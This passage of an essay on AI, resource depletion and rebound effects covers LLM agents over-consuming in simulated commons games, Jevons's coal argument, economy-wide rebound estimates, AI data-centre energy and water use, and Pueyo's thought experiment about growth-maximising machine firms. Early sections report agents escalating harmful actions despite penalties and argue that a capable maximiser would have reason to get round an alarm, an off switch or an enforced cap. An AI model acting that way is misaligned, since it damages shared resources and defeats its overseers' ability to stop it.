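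Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble runaway optimisers, but the resemblance is only partial, because the models could see their scores and were scoring terribly. Consuming 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for being so far above the target was more than 100,000 points, so a maximiser would have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including that the models slipped into continuing the pattern of their own recent actions. They chose their examples to illustrate the failures and give no overall rate, so it's unclear how common the behaviour was even in these models.

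This kind of failure could still do real damage. An agent controlling a pump might drain a wetland by repeating its last action on a larger and larger scale, even if more water served none of its goals. A reliable alarm and an off switch would probably be enough to stop it, but a capable maximiser would have a reason to get round them.

### Greater skill

Better models might make fewer of these mistakes. In the 2024 GovSim tests, models that scored higher on questions about the fishery kept it going longer. The best predictor was a test of choosing a sustainable harvest, which accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. The link looks weaker in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which tests eleven models in groups where some members may have more power than others. GPT-4o and o3 reasoned accurately and kept their resource going, but o4-mini and others had near-perfect scores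 on several reasoning tests and still ran out sooner. An agent that knows the sustainable catch can still run out if it can't get the others to respect that limit.

Highly capable agents might also be much better at managing a shared stock, since they could monitor catches, agree on quotas and enforce them. In most of the failures in these experiments, groups emptied a stock they still needed, and greater skill would give them a way to avoid this.

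Greater competence would not give the agents a reason to keep the stock once they no longer needed it. Suppose a perfectly competent agent has the lake to itself, aims only to maximise its total catch, and knows that the game ends after 12 months. Its best plan is to take 50 tons a month for 11 months and then all 100 tons in the last, which destroys the fishery. This yields 650 tons, compared with 600 if it took the sustainable 50 tons every month.

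A superintelligence that had found a better source of whatever the lake provided would be in the same position as that fisher in the final month. Simulated fishery experiments cannot show what the superintelligence would do next, because the agents in them have no other source of resources and the lake contains nothing but fish.

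## Whether efficiency lowers total resource use

Slightly more efficient appliances would have saved the four households' shared battery, and many climate plans rely on the same effect across the world economy. Planners expected better energy efficiency to provide up to 40% of the intended cuts in greenhouse gas emissions over two decades, according to *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021). Highly capable machines could presumably find savings that engineers have missed. But efficiency also makes things cheaper, so people tend to use more of them.

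### Jevons and the blast furnace

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically meant using less of it. He was replying to some people in Britain who feared that the coal mines would run out but were reassured by the thought that engineers would learn to use less. There was plenty of waste to remove, since a good steam engine did only about a sixth of the work that its coal could in theory have done, and an open grate sent at least four-fifths of its heat up the chimney.

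Jevons used blast furnaces to explain how efficiency can raise total coal use. If a better design lets each furnace make the same iron with less coal, profits rise, investors build more furnaces, iron gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. If ten furnaces each cut their coal use from 100 tons to 60, the trade's total falls from 1,000 tons to 600, but with 17 furnaces it reaches 1,020. Where the extra furnaces didn't use up the whole saving, Jevons expected cheap iron to stimulate other coal-burning industries.

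A machine may use no fuel because it is too inefficient to be worth running. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, and Jevons remarks that it consumed no coal "because its rate of consumption was too high". By 1859 the best engines got at least ten times as much work from a given amount of coal as the average engine of 1769, and people used them to drain mines, supply towns with water and drive machinery.

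Jevons reported that in the Scottish iron trade, the coal needed for a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, and total coal use then rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. But these figures don't measure how much of the growth came from the better furnaces. Britain's population had roughly doubled since the start of the century, and its railways and ships needed iron. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called the argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated".

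Jevons also thought that nothing better would ever replace coal, and dismissed petroleum as too scarce. According to the Online Library of Liberty's page on the book, the economist Julian Simon answered that human ingenuity relieves scarcity by finding substitutes and new resources. This is a good reply to the fear that industry will run out of fuel, but it is less reassuring about nature, because the substitutes also have to be taken from nature.

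### Where the savings go

Economists now measure the effect Jevons described as

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kWh a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kWh, but if people respond by using an extra 1 kWh, the rebound is 10% of the expected saving. The table extends the example to other responses.

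| Electricity used with the new model | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 88 kWh | 12 kWh | −20% |
| 90 kWh | 10 kWh | 0% |
| 91 kWh | 9 kWh | 10% |
| 100 kWh | 0 | 100% |
| 105 kWh | −5 kWh | 150% |

The last row describes backfire, also called the Jevons paradox. In the first row, people save more than the engineers expected. This can also happen, and some economists call it super-conservation.

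The owner of a more fuel-efficient car may drive further because each mile costs less, which is called direct rebound. Indirect rebound occurs when the owner spends the money saved on something else that takes energy to provide, such as a flight, or books, which take much less energy per dollar. If many people buy such cars, demand for petrol drops, its price falls, and drivers of older cars buy more of it. Economy-wide rebound includes all these responses and any extra economic growth the improvement causes.

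To measure rebound, economists compare energy use with what it would have been without the improvement, rather than with the previous year's use. Suppose a growing country uses 100 units of energy this year and would use 120 next year with its old engines. If better engines hold next year's use to 110, they save 10 units even though consumption rises. Rising consumption, in Scotland or elsewhere, therefore doesn't prove backfire.

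### A formula for direct rebound

The size of direct rebound depends mainly on how strongly people respond to price. Price elasticity is the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. It is usually negative, because people use less of something when the price rises. Suppose the elasticity of a service, such as miles driven, is always −e, and efficiency rises by a factor of m. The fuel cost of the service falls to 1/m of its old level, so

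use of the service grows by a factor of m^e

Each unit of the service now needs only 1/m as much fuel, so

total fuel use changes by a factor of m^e ÷ m = m^(e − 1)

If efficiency doubles, m is 2 and the service costs half as much.

| Price elasticity | Use of the service | Total fuel use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| −0.3 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 23% |
| −0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% |
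| −1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| −1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 183% |

If efficiency doubles and the elasticity is −0.3, people use the service 1.23 times as much, and fuel use drops to about 0.62 of its old level. With an elasticity of −1.5, they use it 2.83 times as much and burn about 1.41 times the fuel. Efficiency saves fuel whenever the elasticity is between 0 and −1. Gillingham and colleagues use the simpler rule that an elasticity of −0.5 means a rebound of 50%. That is correct for small improvements, but when efficiency doubles, the rebound is 41%.

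The formula also gives a rough test of Jevons's example. If better furnaces alone had caused a thirtyfold rise in iron output, the elasticity would have been about −3.1. Coal was only part of the cost of iron, so customers would have had to respond even more strongly to the price of iron. Other causes probably account for much of the rise.

Most measurements of direct rebound are well below 100%. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD analysis of 76 studies, reports averages of about 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run. The economist Severin Borenstein examined car fuel economy and lighting and found that backfire was unlikely, but that rebound would probably reduce the net savings significantly.

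### What the formula leaves out

Fuel is rarely the whole cost of a service. If it makes up 10% of the cost of running a factory machine, doubling the machine's fuel efficiency lowers the total cost by only 5%. Even if demand has an elasticity of −1.5 with respect to that total cost, output rises by about 8% and fuel use falls to 54% of its old level. An industry can therefore save a lot of energy even when demand is very sensitive to price, provided energy is a small part of that price. By the same reasoning, rebound should be larger in energy-intensive industries, and a review by Brockway and colleagues found that it tends to be.

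The formula also leaves out the cost of the improvement. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a costless breakthrough from an improvement required by a government, which may make the product more expensive or change it in other ways. An efficient car that costs more to buy leaves its owner with less to spend elsewhere. A very capable machine could supply new designs at little cost, so the savings it found would often be closer to the costless breakthrough and might produce more rebound than past regulations did.

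A constant elasticity is unrealistic for large changes. Someone who heats one room may heat three when heating gets cheaper, but once the whole house is warm, another price cut makes little difference. Heun and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound*, set out a framework that accounts for satiated demand, large price changes and the energy needed to make the new equipment.

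Finally, the formula covers only one service. The money people save on that service and the effects on other prices can matter more than any extra use of it.

### Estimates for whole economies

Economy-wide rebound is much harder to measure. Nobody can observe the same country with and without an efficiency improvement, so most researchers simulate the comparison. A computable general equilibrium model represents an economy as a set of equations for producers, households and markets. The researcher raises energy efficiency in the model, often by 5% or 10%, lets prices adjust, and compares energy use with a run that had no improvement.

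Brockway and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of this kind and found a mean rebound of 58% and a median of 55%. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and when researchers varied them, the estimates ranged from about 12% to more than 200%. A 5% efficiency improvement throughout industry produced a rebound of about 30% in a model of the United Kingdom but more than 130% in a model of Scotland, largely because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to the rest of Britain. When its power stations became cheaper to run, they could sell more electricity there.

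In 12 studies that used other methods, the mean rebound was 71%. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may remove more than half of the expected savings. They call the averages crude because the studies don't all define efficiency the same way or count the same kinds of rebound.

Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, explains why theory doesn't settle the matter. In one simple model, with the price of energy held fixed,

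short-run rebound = σ ÷ (1 − energy's share of costs)

where σ measures how readily producers replace labour and equipment with energy when energy becomes effectively cheaper. Some research puts σ between 0.6 and 1. If energy makes up 10% of costs, that range gives a rebound of anywhere from 67% to 111%, so the same model allows a useful saving or backfire. More detailed models can even give a negative rebound. Supplying energy takes a lot of energy, so when customers need less of it, the suppliers use less as well.

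Some newer studies use historical data and make fewer assumptions. In *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect using empirically identified structural vector autoregressions*, Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2021) estimated how energy use, energy prices and national income in the United States affect one another over time. They looked for sudden drops in energy use that the other variables couldn't explain and treated these drops as efficiency improvements. After four years, energy use had returned to about the level expected without them, a rebound of around 100%.

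Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, applied the method to France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. They added data from 41 to 56 other economic series per country to rule out other explanations. Rebound after two years was between 78% and 101%, and the margin of error included 100% for every country.

*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) uses American data from 1976 to 2024 and allows the relationships between the variables to change over time. Rebound was again close to 100% in most periods, and energy use stayed lower for no more than three years after an efficiency improvement. In the monthly data, backfire appeared only around the early 1990s, when energy was getting cheaper and the economy was growing quickly.

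These three studies agree, but none of them measures an efficiency improvement directly. If an unexplained drop in energy use came from something temporary, such as a mild winter, energy use would return to normal by itself and the method would count the return as rebound. Santetti also analyses how far energy use departs from its trend, and such departures tend to fade whatever caused them. True rebound could therefore be well below 100%. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses efficiency gains that arrive together with improvements in labour or equipment, as often happens with a new factory.

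*Reconsidering the Rebound Effect* puts the plausible upper limit of rebound at about 60% and calls the emphasis on backfire a distraction. It argues that rebound very likely makes people better off, since they get more heating or travel for their money. That is a fair point about people's welfare, but cheaper travel does not benefit ecosystems such as wetlands. Stern thinks more research is needed to confirm or reject the estimates near 100%. On present evidence, better efficiency probably lowers energy use somewhat, but by much less than engineers calculate, and it is uncertain whether much of the saving lasts.

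### Growth that outruns efficiency

Even without rebound, total use would rise if other factors made output grow faster than efficiency. Brockway and colleagues report that between 1971 and 2018 the world economy grew by 3.1% a year and its final energy consumption (the energy delivered to users) by 1.8% a year. By 2018, output was about 4.2 times its 1971 level and energy consumption about 2.3 times. Energy use growing more slowly than output is called relative decoupling. The world as a whole has never achieved absolute decoupling of energy use from economic growth.

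A few countries, including the United Kingdom and Denmark, have lowered their total energy use, though only for fairly short periods and partly by moving factories abroad. A country that closes its steelworks and imports steel uses less energy at home, but making that steel still uses energy elsewhere.

Efficiency could improve faster in the future than it has in the past, and many official climate scenarios assume that it will. In those that limit warming to 1.5°C, the energy used per dollar of output falls by about 4% a year on average between 2020 and 2030, compared with 1.2% a year since 1971. Brockway and colleagues doubt such projections because many of the models behind them leave out important kinds of rebound.

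Van Benthem, whose work both reviews discuss, found that economic growth in poorer countries takes about as much energy as it once took in rich ones. This is despite many products on sale in poorer countries today being far more efficient than those rich countries had at the same level of income. People in poorer countries have moved towards goods and services that need more energy. The comparison doesn't show that efficiency caused this shift, but it does show that other changes can easily offset the savings.

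Using less energy doesn't always mean less environmental damage, either. In one model of Swedish households, greater efficiency reduced energy use, with a rebound of about 40%, but raised carbon emissions. Swedish electricity produces little carbon, so saving it avoided fewer emissions than the rest of the economy added in response.

### Farmland

The kind of efficiency that matters most for wildlife may be crop yield per hectare. If people eat a fixed amount, doubling yields frees half the farmland. Supporters of high-yield farming call this land sparing.

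The formula for rebound applies here too. People who already have enough bread don't buy much more when the price drops, so worldwide demand for staple foods should be closer to the −0.3 row of the table than the −1.5 row. Demand for meat, animal feed and fuel crops may respond more strongly. A single region that exports its crops is in a different position, much like Scotland with its electricity, because it can win customers from farmers elsewhere.

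Suppose the world grows 100 units of a crop on 100 hectares, of which 20 are in a forested region. Farmers in that region double their yield, undercut their competitors and triple their output to 60 units, which takes 30 hectares. Total demand rises to 104 units because the crop is cheaper, so farmers elsewhere grow 44 units on 44 hectares.

| | Forested region | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
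| Before | 20 ha | 80 ha | 100 ha |
| After yields double in the forested region | 30 ha | 44 ha | 74 ha |
| The same, but with the forest protected | 20 ha | 62 ha | 82 ha |

The world uses 26% less land, but the region still loses 10 hectares of forest. The 36 hectares that farmers abandon elsewhere won't make up for this loss quickly. They may turn into scrub or housing, and a species that lived only in the cleared forest can't move there. In the last row, where the forest is protected, farmers clear no forest, but more land stays under crops worldwide than if it were unprotected, because they grow more on poorer fields.

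Estimates of how much land an invention has spared also depend on what they assume would have happened without it. Jevons calculated that replacing Britain's yearly coal output with wood would take forests two and a half times the size of the United Kingdom. But without coal, Britain would never have used so much energy, so most of that land was never at risk. Estimates for the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s, have the same problem. Dividing a modern harvest by the old yields gives a large area of "saved" land, but with the old yields food would have been more expensive and farmers would have sold less of it. A sound estimate has to allow prices and consumption to change.

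### When efficiency does spare nature

Efficiency lowers resource use most where demand is close to saturated. Jevons left household coal out of his argument and thought most of the coal families saved would remain for later generations. But saturation in one use doesn't prevent growth in others. Jevons expected railways and factories to reach practical limits eventually, but he thought new applications of coal were "of an unlimited character".

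A tax can stop the service from getting cheaper. If efficiency doubles and a tax doubles the price of fuel, a mile costs the same as before, people drive just as far, and fuel use halves. In practice the tax may have to be higher than this suggests. In a model of Austria that Santetti describes, Kulmer and Seebauer made households 10% more efficient in their use of fossil fuels and found a rebound of 65%. Cancelling that rebound took a fuel tax of 43%, presumably because most of it came from spending on other things. A tax also has to rise as efficiency improves, just as the penalty for clearing a hectare had to rise as the chess robot got better at winning.

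Brockway and Sorrell (2021) list carbon taxes and higher efficiency targets among the possible responses to rebound. Stern describes a model by Fullerton and Ta in which tightening a costly efficiency standard saves more energy than the standard requires, because consumers have less left to spend. But if someone invents a cheaper way to meet an existing standard, the result is backfire. Cars, for example, become cheaper but no more efficient, which encourages people to use more energy.

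An enforced cap limits total use however large the rebound is. Suppose people burn 100 tons of fuel, the government caps use at 80, and efficiency then doubles. With an elasticity of −0.3, people want only 62 tons, so the cap no longer matters. With −1.5, they want 141 tons, and the cap holds consumption at 80. In that second case, greater efficiency also makes each extra ton more valuable to them, so they have more reason to lobby against the cap or cheat. Similarly, legal protection can keep a forest from being cleared however productive the surrounding farms become, but higher yields can give farmers more reason to violate it.

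### Consumers and maximisers

Demand for some goods levels off once people have enough. Few people want a living room at 35°C, for example, however cheap the heating. Total demand has been much slower to level off. Brockway and colleagues cite a study of 185 countries between 1950 and 2014 in which, for most of the sample, 1% higher income per person was associated with about 0.89% more energy use.

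A maximiser doesn't reach this point even for a single good. Suppose a machine that makes parts has a fixed income of $1,000, pays $1 for a unit of energy and has nothing else to buy. It buys 1,000 units however efficient it is, so the rebound is exactly 100%. If the machine sells its parts and spends the proceeds on energy, the rebound can be much larger. Suppose each dollar of energy at first yields parts worth only $0.90, so running the machine loses money and it stands idle, like Savery's engine. If its efficiency then improves by a third, each dollar brings in $1.20. The machine can buy 1,000 units of energy in the first round, 1,200 in the second, 1,440 in the third and so on, until falling prices for its parts or rising prices for energy make further growth unprofitable.

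A consumer facing a fuel tax may drive less and read more, because people have many ways to enjoy themselves. A maximiser with one goal has no alternative, so it would keep paying the tax as long as more energy raised its score. An enforced cap would limit its energy use however efficient it became, but the maximiser would have a constant reason to try to get the cap removed.

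## Electricity, water and materials used by AI, and the savings it could bring

AI computing is a good test of whether efficiency lowers total use, because few technologies have gained efficiency as quickly. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres, which house the servers that train and run the models, rose by 50% in 2025.

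### Energy per task

Google was one of the first companies to publish detailed figures on the electricity its AI uses. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from the servers behind Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds and a thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. AI chips used 58% of this electricity, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines on standby, and overheads such as cooling.

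The figure leaves out the energy used to train the models. It is also a median, which Elsworth and colleagues chose because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. A median suits a typical prompt, but a company's electricity bill depends on the average. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) collects estimates for heavier requests, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives one that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

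| Request | Electricity |
|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, including development | 0.6 Wh |
| Standard request to an AI agent (chips only) | 1.1 Wh |
| Prompt with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 Wh |
| Prompt with 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh |
| Agent request with reasoning (chips only) | 50 Wh |

A small shift towards heavier requests can cancel a large gain in efficiency. Google measured the median Gemini prompt at 0.24 Wh, down from about 8 Wh a year earlier. Suppose 15% of requests became agent tasks using 50 Wh each and the rest stayed at 0.24 Wh. The average request would then use about 8 Wh, while the median would still be 0.24 Wh.

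Demand for simple text could level off, much as demand for heating does. In the IEA slides *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) points out that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The IEA also calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 1% of that electricity. But an agent working on software for hours produces text that nobody has to read, so human reading speed doesn't limit how much of its work people want. Kauf concludes that current investment makes sense only if new uses such as agents grow very quickly.

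### Total electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. Our World in Data attributes 155 TWh of that to AI-focused centres. World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so AI's share was around 0.5%. Data centres' use grew by 17% that year, or about 70 TWh. World consumption grew by 3%, or about 830 TWh, so data centres accounted for less than a tenth of the increase.

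The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). An earlier IEA projection, broken down by Our World in Data, put the total at 945 TWh. In that projection, AI-focused centres triple their use to 465 TWh, and that growth accounts for about two thirds of the total increase. The November projection comes from the agency's "stated policies" scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will keep all their pledges (Evans, 2026, in *IEA*).

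Other estimates are higher. The Energy Institute, using data from S&P Global, puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 788 TWh, although that includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably accounts for 150 to 200 TWh. Estimates of future use differ far more. Ostrovsky calculates that if recent trends continue, AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. If they drew that much power constantly, they would use 876 TWh a year, almost as much as the IEA expects all data centres worldwide to use.

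The two forecasts differ mainly in how much weight they give to shortages. The IEA thinks that a lack of grid connections, electrical equipment and memory chips makes very fast growth less likely before 2030, but that growth could be higher afterwards. Much construction is already planned. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Not every project will go ahead, and those that do will not always run at full power.

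Computing capacity is growing faster than electricity use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record power capacity every ten. At these rates, computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year and power capacity about 2.3 times, so each unit of power supports roughly 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. This is relative decoupling, which has also occurred in the world economy since 1971, but much more slowly.

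### Whether this is backfire

These figures do not show that efficiency has raised AI's energy use, because AI might have spread quickly anyway. Rebound is a comparison with what would have happened without the improvement in efficiency. Suppose AI data centres used 100 units of electricity last year and 150 this year, while the energy needed for each task fell tenfold. The rebound depends on how much electricity they would have used this year at last year's efficiency.

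| Use this year without the improvement | Expected saving | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 108 | −30 | 128% |
| 150 | 135 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 270 | 150 | 44% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 0% |

The same observed rise, from 100 to 150, is compatible with backfire and with no rebound at all.

AI use would probably have grown without cheaper computing. Models have become much more capable, and Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 50 million in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, so a lower price can't have attracted them. But cheaper computing can explain why companies are willing to offer a free service to so many people. The last row of the table is therefore implausible, because it assumes companies would have supplied today's number of answers at ten times the cost.

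AI also differs from the factory machine, which barely got cheaper to run because fuel was only a tenth of its cost. Most of Google's improvement came from better models, which cut energy per prompt 23-fold. Elsworth and colleagues found that each prompt also took far less machine time. The chip cost of each prompt therefore falls along with its electricity cost, which gives price-sensitive customers more reason to buy more.

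*Luccioni, Strubell and colleagues* (2025) have drawn attention to rebound effects in AI. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites them on both direct and indirect rebound. In indirect rebound, a business might spend the time or money that AI saves it on something else that uses resources. Both works stress commercial incentives, but *Expert Assessment* goes further and argues that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in larger markets and more production, which increases harm overall.

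*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) similarly predicts that companies would probably use efficiency gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments, even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times. That would mean a rebound close to or above 100%. The prediction is plausible, but the growth of AI so far doesn't establish it, for the reason shown in the table.

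The shortages are a better guide to the size of the rebound. If companies can't get enough chips and grid connections, they will run everything they have. A more efficient model then lets them complete more tasks on the same machines, and total electricity use hardly changes, so rebound is about 100% however customers respond to price. The IEA expects the shortage of memory chips to last until at least the end of 2027. After that, rebound will depend on how much more AI people want as it gets cheaper, and on whether better models lead companies to build data centres they otherwise wouldn't.

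### Carbon emissions

Carbon dioxide emissions can grow more slowly than electricity use. In its latest projection, the IEA expects emissions from data centres to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026). It expects their electricity use to double over about the same period, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about a sixth. An earlier IEA projection put data centres' emissions at around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity.

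Companies' own figures can look much better than this, partly because of how they count emissions. Elsworth and colleagues credit Google for the clean energy it buys, which gives 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for 2024, while the grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams. The electricity for a median prompt causes 0.023 grams of emissions using the first figure and 0.083 grams using the second. A purchase that leads someone to build a new wind farm cuts emissions, but buying power from an existing one may only change who gets the credit.

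Google's total electricity use kept rising between 2023 and 2024, while its emissions from electricity, counted this way, fell. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that the company has also acknowledged that the further spread of AI may make emissions harder to cut.

### Water, land and materials

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median Gemini prompt uses 0.26 millilitres, or five drops, based on Google's average of 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour its servers use. Mistral AI, a French company, reported 45 millilitres for a typical response from its own assistant, over 170 times as much. The figures are not directly comparable because Mistral's comes from a lifecycle assessment, whereas Google counted only the water its data centres consumed, not any used at power stations.

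If every data centre consumed water at Google's rate, the world total for 2025 would be about half a cubic kilometre, or roughly 1/2,000 of what the Aral Sea once held. But water shortages are local. A site whose servers drew a constant 100 megawatts would consume about 2.8 million litres a day at the same rate, enough for roughly 18,000 people using 150 litres each. Taking that much from a large river would make no noticeable difference, but it could dry out a small wetland in a hot summer.

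Saving water can take more electricity. Google evaporates water because this reduces the energy needed for cooling, but it plans to use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce. That is sensible for the local river, but it is also an example of problem shifting, because the extra electricity has to be generated.

The power supply may need far more land than the buildings. Based on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's rough figure for average sunlight, solar panels that converted a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover about 5,000 square kilometres to generate 1,000 TWh a year. That is almost four times the area of dying forest reported around the Ok Tedi mine, but about 0.003% of the world's land. The panels might do little damage to living things on rooftops or in deserts, but they would do a great deal if forest were cleared for them.

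Data centres also need metals for their chips, power equipment and batteries. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, and warns that some of the critical minerals come from only a few producers. That warning is mainly about supply, while the damage to nature depends more on how miners extract the metals and dispose of the waste than on how many tonnes data centres buy.

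### Concentration in a few places

Data centres can have large local effects that don't show up in global averages. Our World in Data reports that they use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and over a quarter of Virginia's. Builders also tend to choose sites near cities. Of 21 large American AI data centres that Kauf counts as under construction, 19 are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 inhabitants.

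Some companies install their own gas turbines where the grid can't supply enough power quickly, as xAI did for its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Ostrovsky describes an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. More efficient chips would have reduced the gas needed for each calculation, but the company wanted as much computing as it could get, and quickly.

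### What AI could save

AI can also reduce resource use elsewhere. Grid operators use it to spot equipment that is about to fail and to carry more power over existing lines, which can delay building new ones. It can adjust heating and cooling in buildings. The IEA estimates that by improving production processes, AI could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in factories that use a lot of energy.

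The agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI could together save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy delivered to users worldwide. That saving is more than three times what all data centres are likely to use in 2030. If the estimate is right and nothing else changes, AI would save much more energy than it consumes.

But this potential is modelled, and the model assumes that people overcome the barriers to wider adoption. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Much of the necessary data is also fragmented or private, and many machines have no digital connection. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The title of Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* indicates that the savings are so far growing more slowly than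 the demand for power.

The savings from AI are harder to measure than its electricity use, because a meter can record what a data centre uses but not what a building would have used without AI. Researchers could test the savings fairly by switching a building's AI control on and off in alternate weeks, or by comparing many similar buildings, but the result would apply only to buildings of that kind. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, write that research on the effects of deploying AI is still at an early stage and that many recent assessments lack rigour.

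Ostrovsky notes that many of the possible savings would come from older kinds of machine learning that manage energy systems, not from the large language models behind most of the growth in demand. People could therefore get many of these savings without building most of the new data centres. Language models might still contribute by speeding up research on batteries or materials, but those gains are much harder to forecast.

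### Savings and growth together

AI may raise energy use indirectly by making people richer. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to economic growth would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. This percentage is lower than the boost to growth because the agency expects most of the extra income to come from rich countries' office-based services, which need relatively little energy.

If 3% of final energy use is 13 exajoules, 1% is about 4 and 4% is about 17. Data centres using 1,000 TWh add 3.6 exajoules to energy use. The table combines these estimates into a rough net change in annual energy use, in exajoules.

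| | Growth adds 1% | Growth adds 4% |
|---|---|---|
| AI delivers the full saving | −5 | +8 |
| AI delivers half the saving | +1 | +14 |

The calculation combines a 2030 figure for data centres with estimates for 2035, and it attributes to AI the electricity used by all data centres, including those that stream films. It also treats savings and growth as independent, although wider adoption would probably increase both. Even so, AI lowers energy use in only one of the four cases, in which it delivers the full saving and adds little to growth. Rebound could halve the saving as easily as slow adoption could, though part of the rebound would be economic growth already included in the table.

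The IEA concludes that energy policies and technologies matter much more than any AI-driven growth. A carbon tax or a limit on emissions would favour the uses of AI that save energy over those that use more. Without such rules, companies will apply AI wherever it is profitable, including in extraction. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) warns that AI could make oil and gas cheaper to extract, and that AI exploration could cut the cost of deep-sea mining and find more deposits. The sum above counts only energy, so it would count a more efficient seabed mine as a saving even if the mining harmed the animals living there.

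## Machines that serve their owners and still deplete nature

A company that uses AI to find and mine seabed deposits could kill the animals living there even though its machines did exactly what it asked. Several writers argue that obedient machines could ruin the biosphere in this way. Most of them blame competition, which favours the companies and machines that grow fastest.

### Pueyo's thought experiment

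Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines that engineers have already solved the technical problem of giving a superintelligence the goals they intend. Governments support markets but avoid interfering in them, and technology is so advanced that engineering hardly limits what a firm can do. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Firms pay for growth mainly out of retained earnings, the money left after wages, taxes, payments to owners and the cost of worn-out equipment.
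2. Firms that retain more grow faster, so over time they make up more of the economy.
3. Machines take over the important decisions. Whatever goals their programmers chose, competition leaves the machines that maximise their firm's growth.
4. These machines make production extremely efficient.
5. The firms always want to grow and few laws restrain them, so they use what they save to produce more. Pueyo expects "an extreme rebound effect" and widespread ecological disruption.

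The economy then behaves like a maximiser, although nobody designed it to. Pueyo gives no figure for the rebound. Most estimates from real economies are 100% or lower, but people do much of the spending in those economies, and their demand for some goods levels off. In Pueyo's economy, the main buyers are other firms that invest whatever they earn, so a much larger rebound is plausible if the other assumptions hold.

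Pueyo expects energy to become the common limit on growth. With good enough technology, a firm could use energy to recover metals scattered through the environment, so a shortage of copper would be a shortage of energy. Today, no amount of energy can replace an overfished species, but future firms might manufacture substitutes with the properties buyers want. If a factory could make something indistinguishable from tuna, nobody would need to catch the fish, but no firm would lose money if pollution killed them either.

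Pueyo also compares efficient economies to mature ecosystems, which tend to use resources more efficiently and replace their parts more slowly. Once an ecosystem reaches the limits of its surroundings, its production levels off or declines. But few seedlings can grow in the shade of a mature forest, even though the forest may waste little light. Similarly, a machine economy might stop growing without leaving room for other life.

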